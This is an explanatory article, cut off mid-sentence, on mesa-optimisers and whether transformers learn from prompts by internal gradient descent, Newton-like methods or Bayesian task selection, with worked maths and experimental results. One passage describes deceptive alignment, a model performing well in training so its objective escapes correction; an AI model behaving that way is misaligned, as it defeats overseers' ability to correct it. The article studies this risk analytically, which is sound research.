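# Mesa-objectives in language models: what results on simple learning tasks do and do not show

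## Optimisers inside trained models, and learning from a prompt

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model, or part of one, that runs its own optimisation process each time someone uses it. The concept comes from AI safety researchers, who worried that such a model might pursue an objective its developers never chose. It has since led to the hypothesis that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from the examples in a prompt by solving a small optimisation problem while their weights stay fixed. Small transformers (the type of network most language models use) can learn to do this on simple problems such as linear regression. Researchers disagree about whether training on text produces anything similar, and about what the resulting optimiser would optimise.

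### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A system can produce a useful result without being an optimiser in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either, because they only apply rules that training has tuned for low error.

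Training a network always involves a base optimiser, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, called the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search when it processes an input, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion that ranks the candidates in that search is its mesa-objective. The prefix serves as the opposite of "meta", since a mesa-optimiser sits one level below the training procedure and a meta-optimiser one level above. The term describes the algorithm that the network implements and does not imply a small agent somewhere inside it. A plainer term is internal optimisation, meaning optimisation within the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output.

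Developers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Gradient descent keeps whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores in training, so the mesa-objective can match the base objective on every training example and still differ from it on other inputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things earn the same reward in training, but they can earn different rewards in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

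In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger used a similar maze to explain why the definition is based on mechanism. Behaviour on the training data does not show which internal objective a model has, or whether it has one at all rather than a collection of heuristics, even though these differences may lead to very different behaviour on new inputs. Claims about language models face the same problem, because a model that answers well after a few examples might do so by optimisation or by some other means.

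Why would training produce an internal optimiser at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the base optimiser has a budget of $P$ bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can apply $x$ bits of search by itself, in whatever situation it meets, costs $f(x)$ of that budget. Training has to divide the rest among all $N$ situations, so each situation receives

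$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. Internal search counts in full everywhere, while the tuning done in training shrinks as $N$ grows. It pays to add internal search until one more bit of it would cost $N$ bits of training budget. More varied environments therefore favour mesa-optimisers, and text is about as varied as training data gets. But the model rests, as its inventors concede, on many questionable simplifications, and they name a pressure in the other direction too. Where computation per output is scarce, training does better to work out heuristics in advance than to leave the work to a search at run time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each output, so this pressure applies to language models as well.

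### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning is improvement on a task from information in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with French words and their English translations. With one more word added to their illustration, a prompt with three examples looks like this:

> maison → house, chat → cat, chien → dog, arbre →

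A capable language model continues with "tree". Nobody has told it that the task is translation, and nobody has retrained it.

It is less clear what the model has learned from the three pairs. A model trained on large amounts of text has processed many examples of French and English side by side, so the pairs may only indicate which familiar task the user wants. Using the prompt to identify a task already learned in training is called task recognition. If the pairs had followed a newly invented rule, the model would have had to work it out from the prompt. Garg and colleagues took up the subject because it was unclear whether language models were recognising familiar tasks or learning new ones from the prompt.

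"In-context learning" can also mean any use of earlier text, including explanations and corrections, to do better on later text. Most experiments on internal optimisation study the narrower kind, in which the prompt supplies inputs paired with outputs.

### How a network with fixed weights can hold a temporary model

A network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, do not. The operation that matters most here is attention, which moves information between positions in the input. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. At every position an attention head multiplies this vector by learned matrices to produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query at the current position $t$ with the keys at all positions up to $t$, and outputs a weighted sum of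 the values:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i$$

The weight $a_{t,i}$ is large where key $i$ matches the query well. Standard transformers compute the weights with a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them add up to one. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the plain inner product $k_i^\top q_t$ as the weight. The sum can then be regrouped:

$$\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)q_t=W_t\,q_t$$

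The head builds the matrix $W_t$ from the prompt, so $W_t$ is not one of the trained weights. It acts on the query exactly as the weight matrix of a small linear network would.

For example, suppose each key is the input of an example and each value is its label, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3. Then $W_t$ is (2, 3), and for the query (1, 1) the head outputs 5, as the rule $y=2x_1+3x_2$ gives. If the labels are 4 and 7 instead, the same head, with the same trained weights, fits a different model, $y=4x_1+7x_2$, and outputs 11 for the same query.

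The inputs here are unusually convenient because they are at right angles to each other and have length one. For random inputs, the sum is a crude estimate of the rule. Garg and colleagues use an averaged version of it as one of their simple baselines, and their trained transformer easily beats it. Further attention layers can in principle refine the estimate, for instance by taking steps of gradient descent. Parameters such as $W_t$, which belong to a temporary model held in activations and fitted to the current context, are called fast weights.

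### Two training objectives

Much of the evidence for internal optimisation comes from transformers that researchers trained directly on prompts made of input-label pairs. In this supervised-prompt training, each prompt starts with a freshly drawn function $f$ and random inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and the model $M_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, has to predict every label from the pairs before it:

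$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{f,x}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\ell\Big(M_\theta\big(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i,f(x_i),x_{i+1}\big),\ f(x_{i+1})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error. Language models begin with next-token prediction on text, in which the model assigns a probability to each token $w_{t+1}$ given all the tokens before it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p_\theta\big(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t\big)\right]$$

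Both formulas score predictions made from what came earlier in a sequence, and the same architecture can be used for both. Garg and colleagues used a model from the GPT-2 family, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, but trained it from scratch and without any text. When every prompt carries a new function and the supply of functions is large, a model can predict the labels well only by inferring the function from the pairs, so the first formula directly trains the model to learn in context. The second formula contains no function or pairs, so if a language model learns from examples in its prompt, it does so because that ability helped somewhere in predicting ordinary text.

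von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, make the same distinction when they call in-context learning under the first objective "forced" by the training regime. Their own experiments fall between the two. They trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do, but the sequences were synthetic observations from simulated dynamical systems. Because those observations are vectors of real numbers, the loss was squared error and not the log-probability of a word. The phrase "next-token prediction" thus covers quite different experiments, and a result under that heading need not be a result about text.

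### Two meanings of "mesa-optimiser"

von Oswald and colleagues took the term from the safety literature and gave it a precise mathematical content. On their hypothesis, the transformer builds a temporary linear model with parameters $\Phi$, which predicts each observation $s_{i+1}$ from the one before it, and it fits $\Phi$ by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\rVert^2$$

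This is a mesa-objective. It scores the temporary parameters $\Phi$ on the model's current sequence, whereas the base objective scores the permanent weights $\theta$ over all training sequences. A mesa-optimiser in this sense is a process that fits a predictor to the context.

The safety arguments mostly concern a process that searches for actions or plans that serve a goal, as the maze agent does. The 2019 definition is loose enough to cover both this kind of search and fitting a predictor, though one can question whether fitting a predictor strictly meets it, because the definition requires an objective that the system represents explicitly. A layer that computes the gradient of squared error may not represent one. It applies a fixed formula, and there may be no part of it that someone could replace to make it minimise a different loss.

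The two senses differ greatly in how they bear on the risks that Hubinger and colleagues describe. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model scores well during training so that training will not change its objective. They argue that this requires the model to have an objective that extends across weight updates, some understanding that training selects it for its performance, and an expectation that the selection will end. A least-squares fit to a few dozen numbers meets none of these conditions, and nothing in it carries over from one prompt to the next. Such a fit can show that gradient descent can install an optimisation process that nobody programmed. That is evidence about whether mesa-optimisers arise, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have dangerous goals.

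*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from a research training programme, separates the technical sense of mesa-optimisation from the sense that matters for safety, which it ties to long-term planning. It also describes the internals of language models as less tidy than a least-squares solver. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of explicit search and does little or no search in that second. If language models work like that, they may contain no clean optimiser, and studying one in a toy network may teach little about larger models. The post argues this from the limits of the architecture and offers no experiments, so it is best read as a prediction.

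### The open question

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) stated the central unknown in their research agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*: "for which mesa-objectives do transformers support mesa-optimization?" They considered the evidence overwhelming that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks by internal optimisation. But they found very little work on more complex learning tasks, and thought it unclear whether training on language would lead to internal optimisation at all. Even for linear regression, the best-studied case, researchers disagreed about which algorithm the trained network runs. The candidates included gradient descent and an iterative form of Newton's method.

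The word "support" can cover claims of very different strength. A mathematical construction can prove that some setting of the weights carries out a given optimisation, but not that training would find it. An experiment can show that training does find it when the prompts consist of regression problems. Neither establishes that gradient descent on text would produce the same optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues call this last issue reachability. Gradient descent is a local method, so it needs a path of fairly steady improvement to reach an algorithm, and much of an optimiser may have to be in place before any of it helps.

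Researchers hold three main views on how language models learn from prompts. Some think that transformers do so by internal optimisation, fitting a temporary model to the context, and that the small-scale experiments show this mechanism. Others think that a prompt mainly selects among tasks and patterns the model learned in training, with little new fitting. A third group accepts the results on simple tasks but doubts that they apply to language models, because language modelling differs too much from regression in its data and training objective.

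## The case that transformers learn from prompts by internal optimisation

The best evidence that transformers learn from prompts by internal optimisation comes from supervised-prompt training. A transformer trained only on linear regression problems predicts almost as well as the best possible method. Its predictions improve from layer to layer, much as an optimisation algorithm's improve from step to step. In the simplest networks, researchers can identify an optimisation step directly in the trained weights. The evidence is less direct for networks closer to those in everyday use.

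### How closely trained transformers match least squares

For each prompt, Garg and colleagues drew a new weight vector $w$ and a set of inputs from a 20-dimensional standard normal distribution, then labelled each input $x$ with $w^\top x$. The transformer processed about 32 million such prompts over 500,000 training steps. The natural baseline is ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on the examples. Because the labels contain no noise, 20 examples determine the 20 weights, and least squares makes no error from that point on. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

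Memorisation cannot explain these numbers. Garg and colleagues calculated that a model which reused the best-fitting of the 32 million weight vectors from its training would have an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 different weight vectors. It did nearly as well as the original, although reusing the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5.

Prompts unlike those in training tell us more about the method. In one test the signs of all the coordinates were the same across the examples, while the query usually had different signs. The error after 40 examples was only 0.004, so the model was not just copying the labels of nearby examples. Changes of scale did far more damage. With inputs three times as large as in training, the error after 40 examples rose to 0.58, and with inputs a third of the size it rose to 0.30. Exact least squares would have made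 no error in either case. The model had learned a regression method, but one tuned to the inputs it trained on. (The same recipe also worked for sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.)

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the method by comparing a trained transformer with textbook algorithms. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, the transformer's predictions agreed closely with least squares and much less well with nearest neighbours or a single step of gradient descent. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Least squares conventionally takes the shortest one, and the transformer's predictions still matched it.

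With noisy labels, the better method is ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors. Writing $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, its solution is

$$\hat w=(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\sum_i x_iy_i$$

If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the true weights have variance $\tau^2$, ridge regression has the lowest expected error when $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and each time the ridge predictor closest to the transformer had this value of $\lambda$.

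This result is less informative about mechanism than it looks, because ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible predictor for these prompts. Any network that trains well enough will match its predictions, whatever algorithm the network uses internally. Smaller networks are more informative because they cannot reach this optimum. Of the algorithms compared, one step of gradient descent matched the one-layer models best, though still poorly. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares.

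Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover quantities from the transformer's activations. The probes could recover $\sum_i x_iy_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. The team called this evidence preliminary. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

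### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific mechanism. (Several of them later took part in the experiments on simulated dynamical systems.) They start from a linear model that predicts $Wx$, and from its squared loss averaged over the $N$ examples in the prompt:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

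A step of gradient descent from starting weights $W_0$, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,\nabla L(W_0)=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

With its own weights fixed, a transformer can still get the effect of this step. After the step, the error on example $j$ is

$$(W_0+\Delta W)x_j-y_j=W_0x_j-(y_j-\Delta W x_j)$$

The right-hand side describes a model with the old weights $W_0$ and a different label, $y_j-\Delta Wx_j$. So changing the labels this way has the same effect on the errors as changing the weights. The labels are in the activations, which an attention layer can change.

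Suppose each token holds an input together with its label, $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$. A linear-attention layer updates every token by

$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+P\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_Ve_i\,(W_Ke_i)^\top(W_Qe_j)$$

where $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ produce the keys, queries and values, and $P$ is a final projection. von Oswald and colleagues set these matrices to

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$$

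The keys and queries keep only the inputs, so the attention weight between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value for token $i$ is the starting model's error on that example, $W_0x_i-y_i$, placed in the label position. The layer therefore adds to the label of token $j$

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j=-\Delta Wx_j$$

This is exactly the change that a gradient step requires. The query token has no label, so its label position starts with $-W_0x$. The layer turns this into $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$, and the output stage flips the sign to give the updated model's prediction.

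Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a starting weight of 0. The gradient of the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[(0-2)\cdot1+(0-4)\cdot2\big]=-5$$

With step size 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.5, and the prediction is $0.5\times3=1.5$. In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are −2 and −4. The query 3 gives attention weights of 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is $-2\cdot3-4\cdot6=-30$. Multiplying by $\eta/N=0.05$ and flipping the sign gives 1.5, the same prediction as the gradient step. With step size 0.4, the gradient step moves the weight to 2, and the attention layer outputs $0.2\times30=6$, which is the least-squares answer because $y=2x$ fits both examples perfectly.

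Each further layer takes another step. After a step of size 0.1, the labels in the two example tokens have shrunk from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, which are the remaining errors. A second layer of the same kind fits these errors, and the total weight becomes 0.875, the same as after two ordinary steps of gradient descent.

Newton's method would also give the answer 6, so that answer does not show that a layer runs gradient descent. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. With one input dimension, the curvature is a single number, here $\tfrac12(1^2+2^2)=2.5$, and dividing by 2.5 is the same as using a step size of 0.4. With several dimensions, the curvature is a matrix, and Newton's method rescales the step differently in different directions, which a single step size cannot do.

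Even in one dimension, the two methods give different results if the scale of the inputs changes between prompts. Suppose the examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule. The curvature rises to 10, but Newton's method still finds the weight 2. Gradient descent with its step size fixed at 0.4 overshoots to a weight of 8 and predicts 24 for the query 3.

### What training finds

To test whether training arrives at these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer from small random weights on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared it with one step of gradient descent using the best fixed step size. The two had the same loss and made nearly identical predictions on 10,000 new problems. After a simple rescaling, which does not affect what the layer computes, the trained matrices visibly matched those of the construction. Averaging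 the trained and constructed weights gave a layer with the same loss, which would be unlikely if the two worked in different ways.

The layer also failed as gradient descent does when the test inputs covered a wider range than the training inputs. The fixed step size was then too large, as in the example with doubled inputs, and the loss of both methods rose together. A layer that had learned to solve least squares exactly would have handled the wider range. Few claims about how a neural network works internally have such direct support, though this network is about as simple as an attention model can be.

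With more layers, the trained networks did better than the same number of gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce their behaviour with a variant they called GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma S)\,x_j$$

For a suitable $\gamma$, this evens out the curvature between directions, so later steps make faster progress. A network that applied one layer twice matched GD++'s predictions, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones still worked. A network with five separate layers matched GD++ almost perfectly once each layer had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The evidence for the deeper network therefore comes mainly from its behaviour.

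Putting the softmax back also weakened the match with gradient descent. A single softmax head could not reproduce one step, but two heads came much closer because training made the unwanted parts of their outputs largely cancel.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out mathematically which weights minimise the training loss of a linear-attention model. For a single layer, they proved that the optimum performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$:

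$$w_1=w_0-A\,\nabla L(w_0)$$

If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along their $i$-th principal direction and the prompt contains $n$ examples, the best $A$ multiplies the gradient along that direction by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

With many examples this is close to $1/\lambda_i$, so the layer multiplies the gradient by a smaller factor in directions where the inputs vary a lot and by a larger one where they vary little. The second term in the denominator shortens all the steps when there are few examples. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, $A$ reduces to a single step size and the layer performs plain gradient descent, as in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett soon proved, as Ahn and colleagues note, that training the weights by gradient descent reaches the optimum in this single-layer case, the only one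 the proof covers.

The results for deeper models are weaker. Ahn and colleagues proved that, among weights that make every layer take a preconditioned gradient step, there is a point where the loss is flat or very nearly flat, but they did not prove that this point is the best one. When they trained three-layer models on inputs with uneven variances, the learned matrices approached the predicted preconditioner and the loss fell almost to zero. Plain gradient descent did not fit. But they had fixed the form of the weights so that each layer could only take a preconditioned gradient step. The experiment therefore shows which preconditioner training finds, not whether an unconstrained transformer would use gradient descent at all. With a looser constraint, training also found the input transformation of GD++.

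In a standard transformer, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found a closer match to a different algorithm. Iterative Newton's method builds up an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$ and computes the weights from it:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_k\sum_i x_iy_i$$

It is called a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the loss, whereas plain gradient descent is a first-order method and uses only the slope. In the example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5 and the correct weight is 2. If both methods start from a weight of 1, with a step size of 0.2 for gradient descent and $M_0=0.1$ for Newton's method, they proceed as follows:

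| Updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error. Each update of Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the correct weight, and so doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match its answer. If each layer performs a fixed number of Newton updates, the number of gradient steps needed to match them grows exponentially with the number of layers.

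Fu and colleagues tested for this difference in speed. They trained the same 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues on the same 20-dimensional problems, then fitted a new output stage to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. For each layer, they found how many steps of each algorithm gave the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially. This difference in growth is the evidence for Newton's method, because the errors themselves resemble those of both algorithms (a similarity of 0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent, where 1 is perfect). An LSTM, an older type of network, did not improve from layer to layer when they trained it on the same task, so fitting new output stages does not by itself produce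 the pattern.

They also trained and tested transformers on inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps on such problems, far more than 12 layers could plausibly carry out, yet the transformer still kept pace with Newton's method. Each prompt had its own randomly chosen directions, so no single preconditioner stored in the weights could have suited them all. This is a serious problem for extending Ahn and colleagues' account, in which the preconditioner reflects the average training prompt, to full transformers.

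The case for Newton's method also has gaps. Fu and colleagues compared outputs, not weights, and BFGS, another second-order algorithm, gave the same steady layer-by-layer match. They therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method uses $k+8$ layers for $k$ iterations. A 12-layer network built that way would manage four iterations, but the trained network's last layers matched about 21, so it must work differently from that construction. Garg and colleagues' model, trained only on inputs with equal variance in every direction, also stopped improving after about ten examples when the variance was strongly uneven. Whatever second-order method these transformers learn, it seems to depend on the training prompts and is not a general-purpose solver.

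Later work has narrowed the disagreement. In a footnote to a revised version of their paper, Fu and colleagues report that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and reaches second-order speed. GD++ shows how this can happen. After one of its input transformations, the matrix $S$ becomes

$$S-2\gamma S^2+\gamma^2S^3$$

In GD++, the highest power of $S$ triples with every layer, while under plain gradient descent it rises by one per step. Fu and colleagues attribute the speed of Newton's method to its exponentially growing powers of $S$. By that criterion, GD++ belongs with Newton's method, although each of its layers only takes a gradient step and rescales the inputs. Much of the dispute was therefore about what to call an algorithm that has features of both gradient descent and Newton's method.

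*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the constructions. It proved that two layers of linear attention can carry out one Newton step for inverting a matrix, and that linear attention combined with ordinary feed-forward layers can approximate a second-order method for logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of numbers.

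The choice between these algorithms matters fairly little for the broader claim of internal optimisation, because they all reduce the same squared error on the examples in the prompt and differ only in how fast they do it. But the dispute shows how hard it is to identify an algorithm from outside, even on a problem where the best answer is known exactly.

### From regression to language models

von Oswald and colleagues drew a much broader hypothesis from their results. They proposed that when transformers train to predict sequences, their in-context learning consists of gradient-based optimisation of an internal loss built from the context. They expected language models to learn from prompts by similar mechanisms.

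Text differs from their regression prompts in at least two ways, and they partly addressed both. The first is that text does not pack an input and its label into a single token. When they put inputs and labels in separate tokens and trained a two-layer network, the first layer began to combine each input with the label after it, shortly before the loss dropped to the level of one gradient step. They concluded that the first layer copies inputs and labels into the same token, and the second layer then learns from these pairs. This was encouraging because researchers had already found copying circuits in language models called induction heads, which are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it.

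The other difference is that few problems in language are linear. A transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, could turn the inputs into features that a linear model can fit well enough. On a task of fitting sine waves, a transformer with one feed-forward layer and one attention layer behaved very much like a small neural network after one step of gradient descent on its last layer.

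Follow-up work tested next-token prediction on synthetic sequences and introduced the mesa-layer, which directly solves the least-squares problem over the context. Other researchers looked for signs of gradient descent in GPT models. But the evidence for the original hypothesis came entirely from small networks and regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this, expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and wrote that gradient descent might be one of many ways in-context learning arises. They also had not covered noisy data. Akyürek and colleagues claimed only that some in-context learning involves familiar algorithms, and left language models to later experiments.

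## The case that prompts select what the model already knows

No regression method could work out from the English translations of *maison*, *chat* and *chien* that *arbre* means "tree", so a language model that is given those examples and translates *arbre* correctly must have learned the word in training. On the rival view, most prompts work this way: the model recognizes a task it already knows and fits nothing new to the examples.

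### Inferring the task from the examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave this idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality often follows a name, and an occupation follows the nationality. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it infers the concept from the opening text, so next-token prediction rewards that inference. The same inference works on a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and ends with Marie Curie. The examples share a concept, under which the next word is probably "Polish".

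The prediction averages over all the concepts that the prompt might have:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

The last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the concept's prior probability, which reflects how common the concept was in training, times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

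Take a model that knows two tasks. Task A has a prior probability of 0.9 and task B has 0.1, but each demonstration in the prompt is five times likelier under B. After two demonstrations, the probability of B is

$$\frac{0.1\times5^2}{0.1\times5^2+0.9}=\frac{2.5}{3.4}\approx0.74$$

It rises from 0.36 after the first demonstration to 0.93 after the third. The model switches from giving task A's answers to giving task B's, while its ability to do either task stays the same.

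Xie and colleagues proved that such selection succeeds as the number of examples $n$ grows. The prompt multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If B is the right task in the example above, $r_n$ for A is $-\log 5$, so A's relative weight falls by a factor of five with each demonstration. Prompts do not look like training documents, since a biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. The proof therefore requires each example to carry more information about the concept than these unnatural transitions can obscure. Longer examples help because their inputs also carry information about the concept.

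On a small synthetic dataset built this way, both transformers and LSTMs learned from prompts, and this learning depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. LSTMs have no attention layers, so this kind of in-context learning can occur without the attention-based gradient steps that von Oswald and colleagues described.

The theory assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the training documents. Real language models seem to depart from exact Bayesian inference. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's predictions should stay the same, on average, after it is given further examples generated from them. This is called the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it. Bayes' rule may still approximate their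 behavior well.

### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

If a prompt mainly identifies a task, the labels in its examples need not be correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. They used each model in two ways, choosing either the most likely label given the input or the label that made the input most likely, and counted the results as 12 models. They tested most of these on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all 12 models by no more than 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

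Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from inputs. When the examples were not laid out as pairs of inputs and labels, the model performed about as well as it did with no examples. Using more than eight examples hardly improved performance.

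One of the six models, MetaICL, had been trained further on prompts made of labelled examples from many datasets. Random labels lowered its score by less than one point. This is evidence against the view that training on such prompts always produces a learner like the regression solvers. A network must use the input-output pairs to solve a regression prompt, but for familiar language tasks the input and the list of possible answers are often enough. Min and colleagues suspect that the extra training leads a model to use the easier clues and ignore the rest.

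The averages hide exceptions, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Random labels are also a fairly weak test. In a task with two labels, about half of them are still correct, so they support the reversed rule no more than the usual one. A Bayesian model would stay with the usual rule because that rule has the higher prior.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, therefore reversed every label, so that positive film reviews, for example, were labelled negative. This had little effect on small models' answers. The larger text-davinci-002's answers matched the true labels 90.3% of the time after ordinary examples but only 22.5% of the time after reversed ones, so they mostly followed the new rule. The accuracy of GPT-3, the largest model Min and colleagues had tested, fell only to chance. This partly reconciles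 the two results.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection with the task, and large models lost little accuracy. The models must have learned something from the pairs, though perhaps not much. A model that already separates positive from negative reviews needs only one bit of information to tell which group is "foo".

Their third test is harder to explain as selection, because the function the models had to learn is unlikely to have appeared in the training text. Each prompt contained 32 points, each with 16 random whole-number coordinates, and labels showing whether each point lay above or below a threshold that the prompt did not state. The largest Codex model, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code, beat random guessing by 19%, and smaller ones by no more than 9%. But this success was modest, the models date from 2022 or earlier, and accuracy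 alone does not show what method they used.

Earlier training still affected how models handled reversed labels. Versions of Google's PaLM given extra training to follow instructions were better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", but with reversed labels their accuracy, scored against the original labels, never fell below guessing. The later paper *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of examples, whereas a learner without prior preferences would find both equally easy.

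*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to new labels is consistent with Bayesian learning. It uses a Dirichlet prior, which can be treated as a set of imaginary earlier observations. Suppose the prior is equivalent to ten favourable reviews, nine labelled "positive" and one labelled "negative". After 16 favourable reviews labelled "negative" in the prompt, the probability of "negative" is $(1+16)/(10+16)\approx0.65$. This defends the Bayesian account but somewhat weakens the idea of selection, because the model now estimates a probability from the prompt rather than just picking a task from a list.

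### Induction heads

Bayes' rule does not specify which parts of a network carry out in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed induction heads as the main mechanism. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word. A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" contains the information that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to positions with that information and copies the token there. This copying works even for random tokens, so it does not require stored knowledge of the Dursleys.

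The team, based at the AI company Anthropic, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same short period as the jump. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

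Both changes might have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. Induction normally needs two layers because the key at each position must contain information about the previous token. They therefore let each head blend neighbouring keys:

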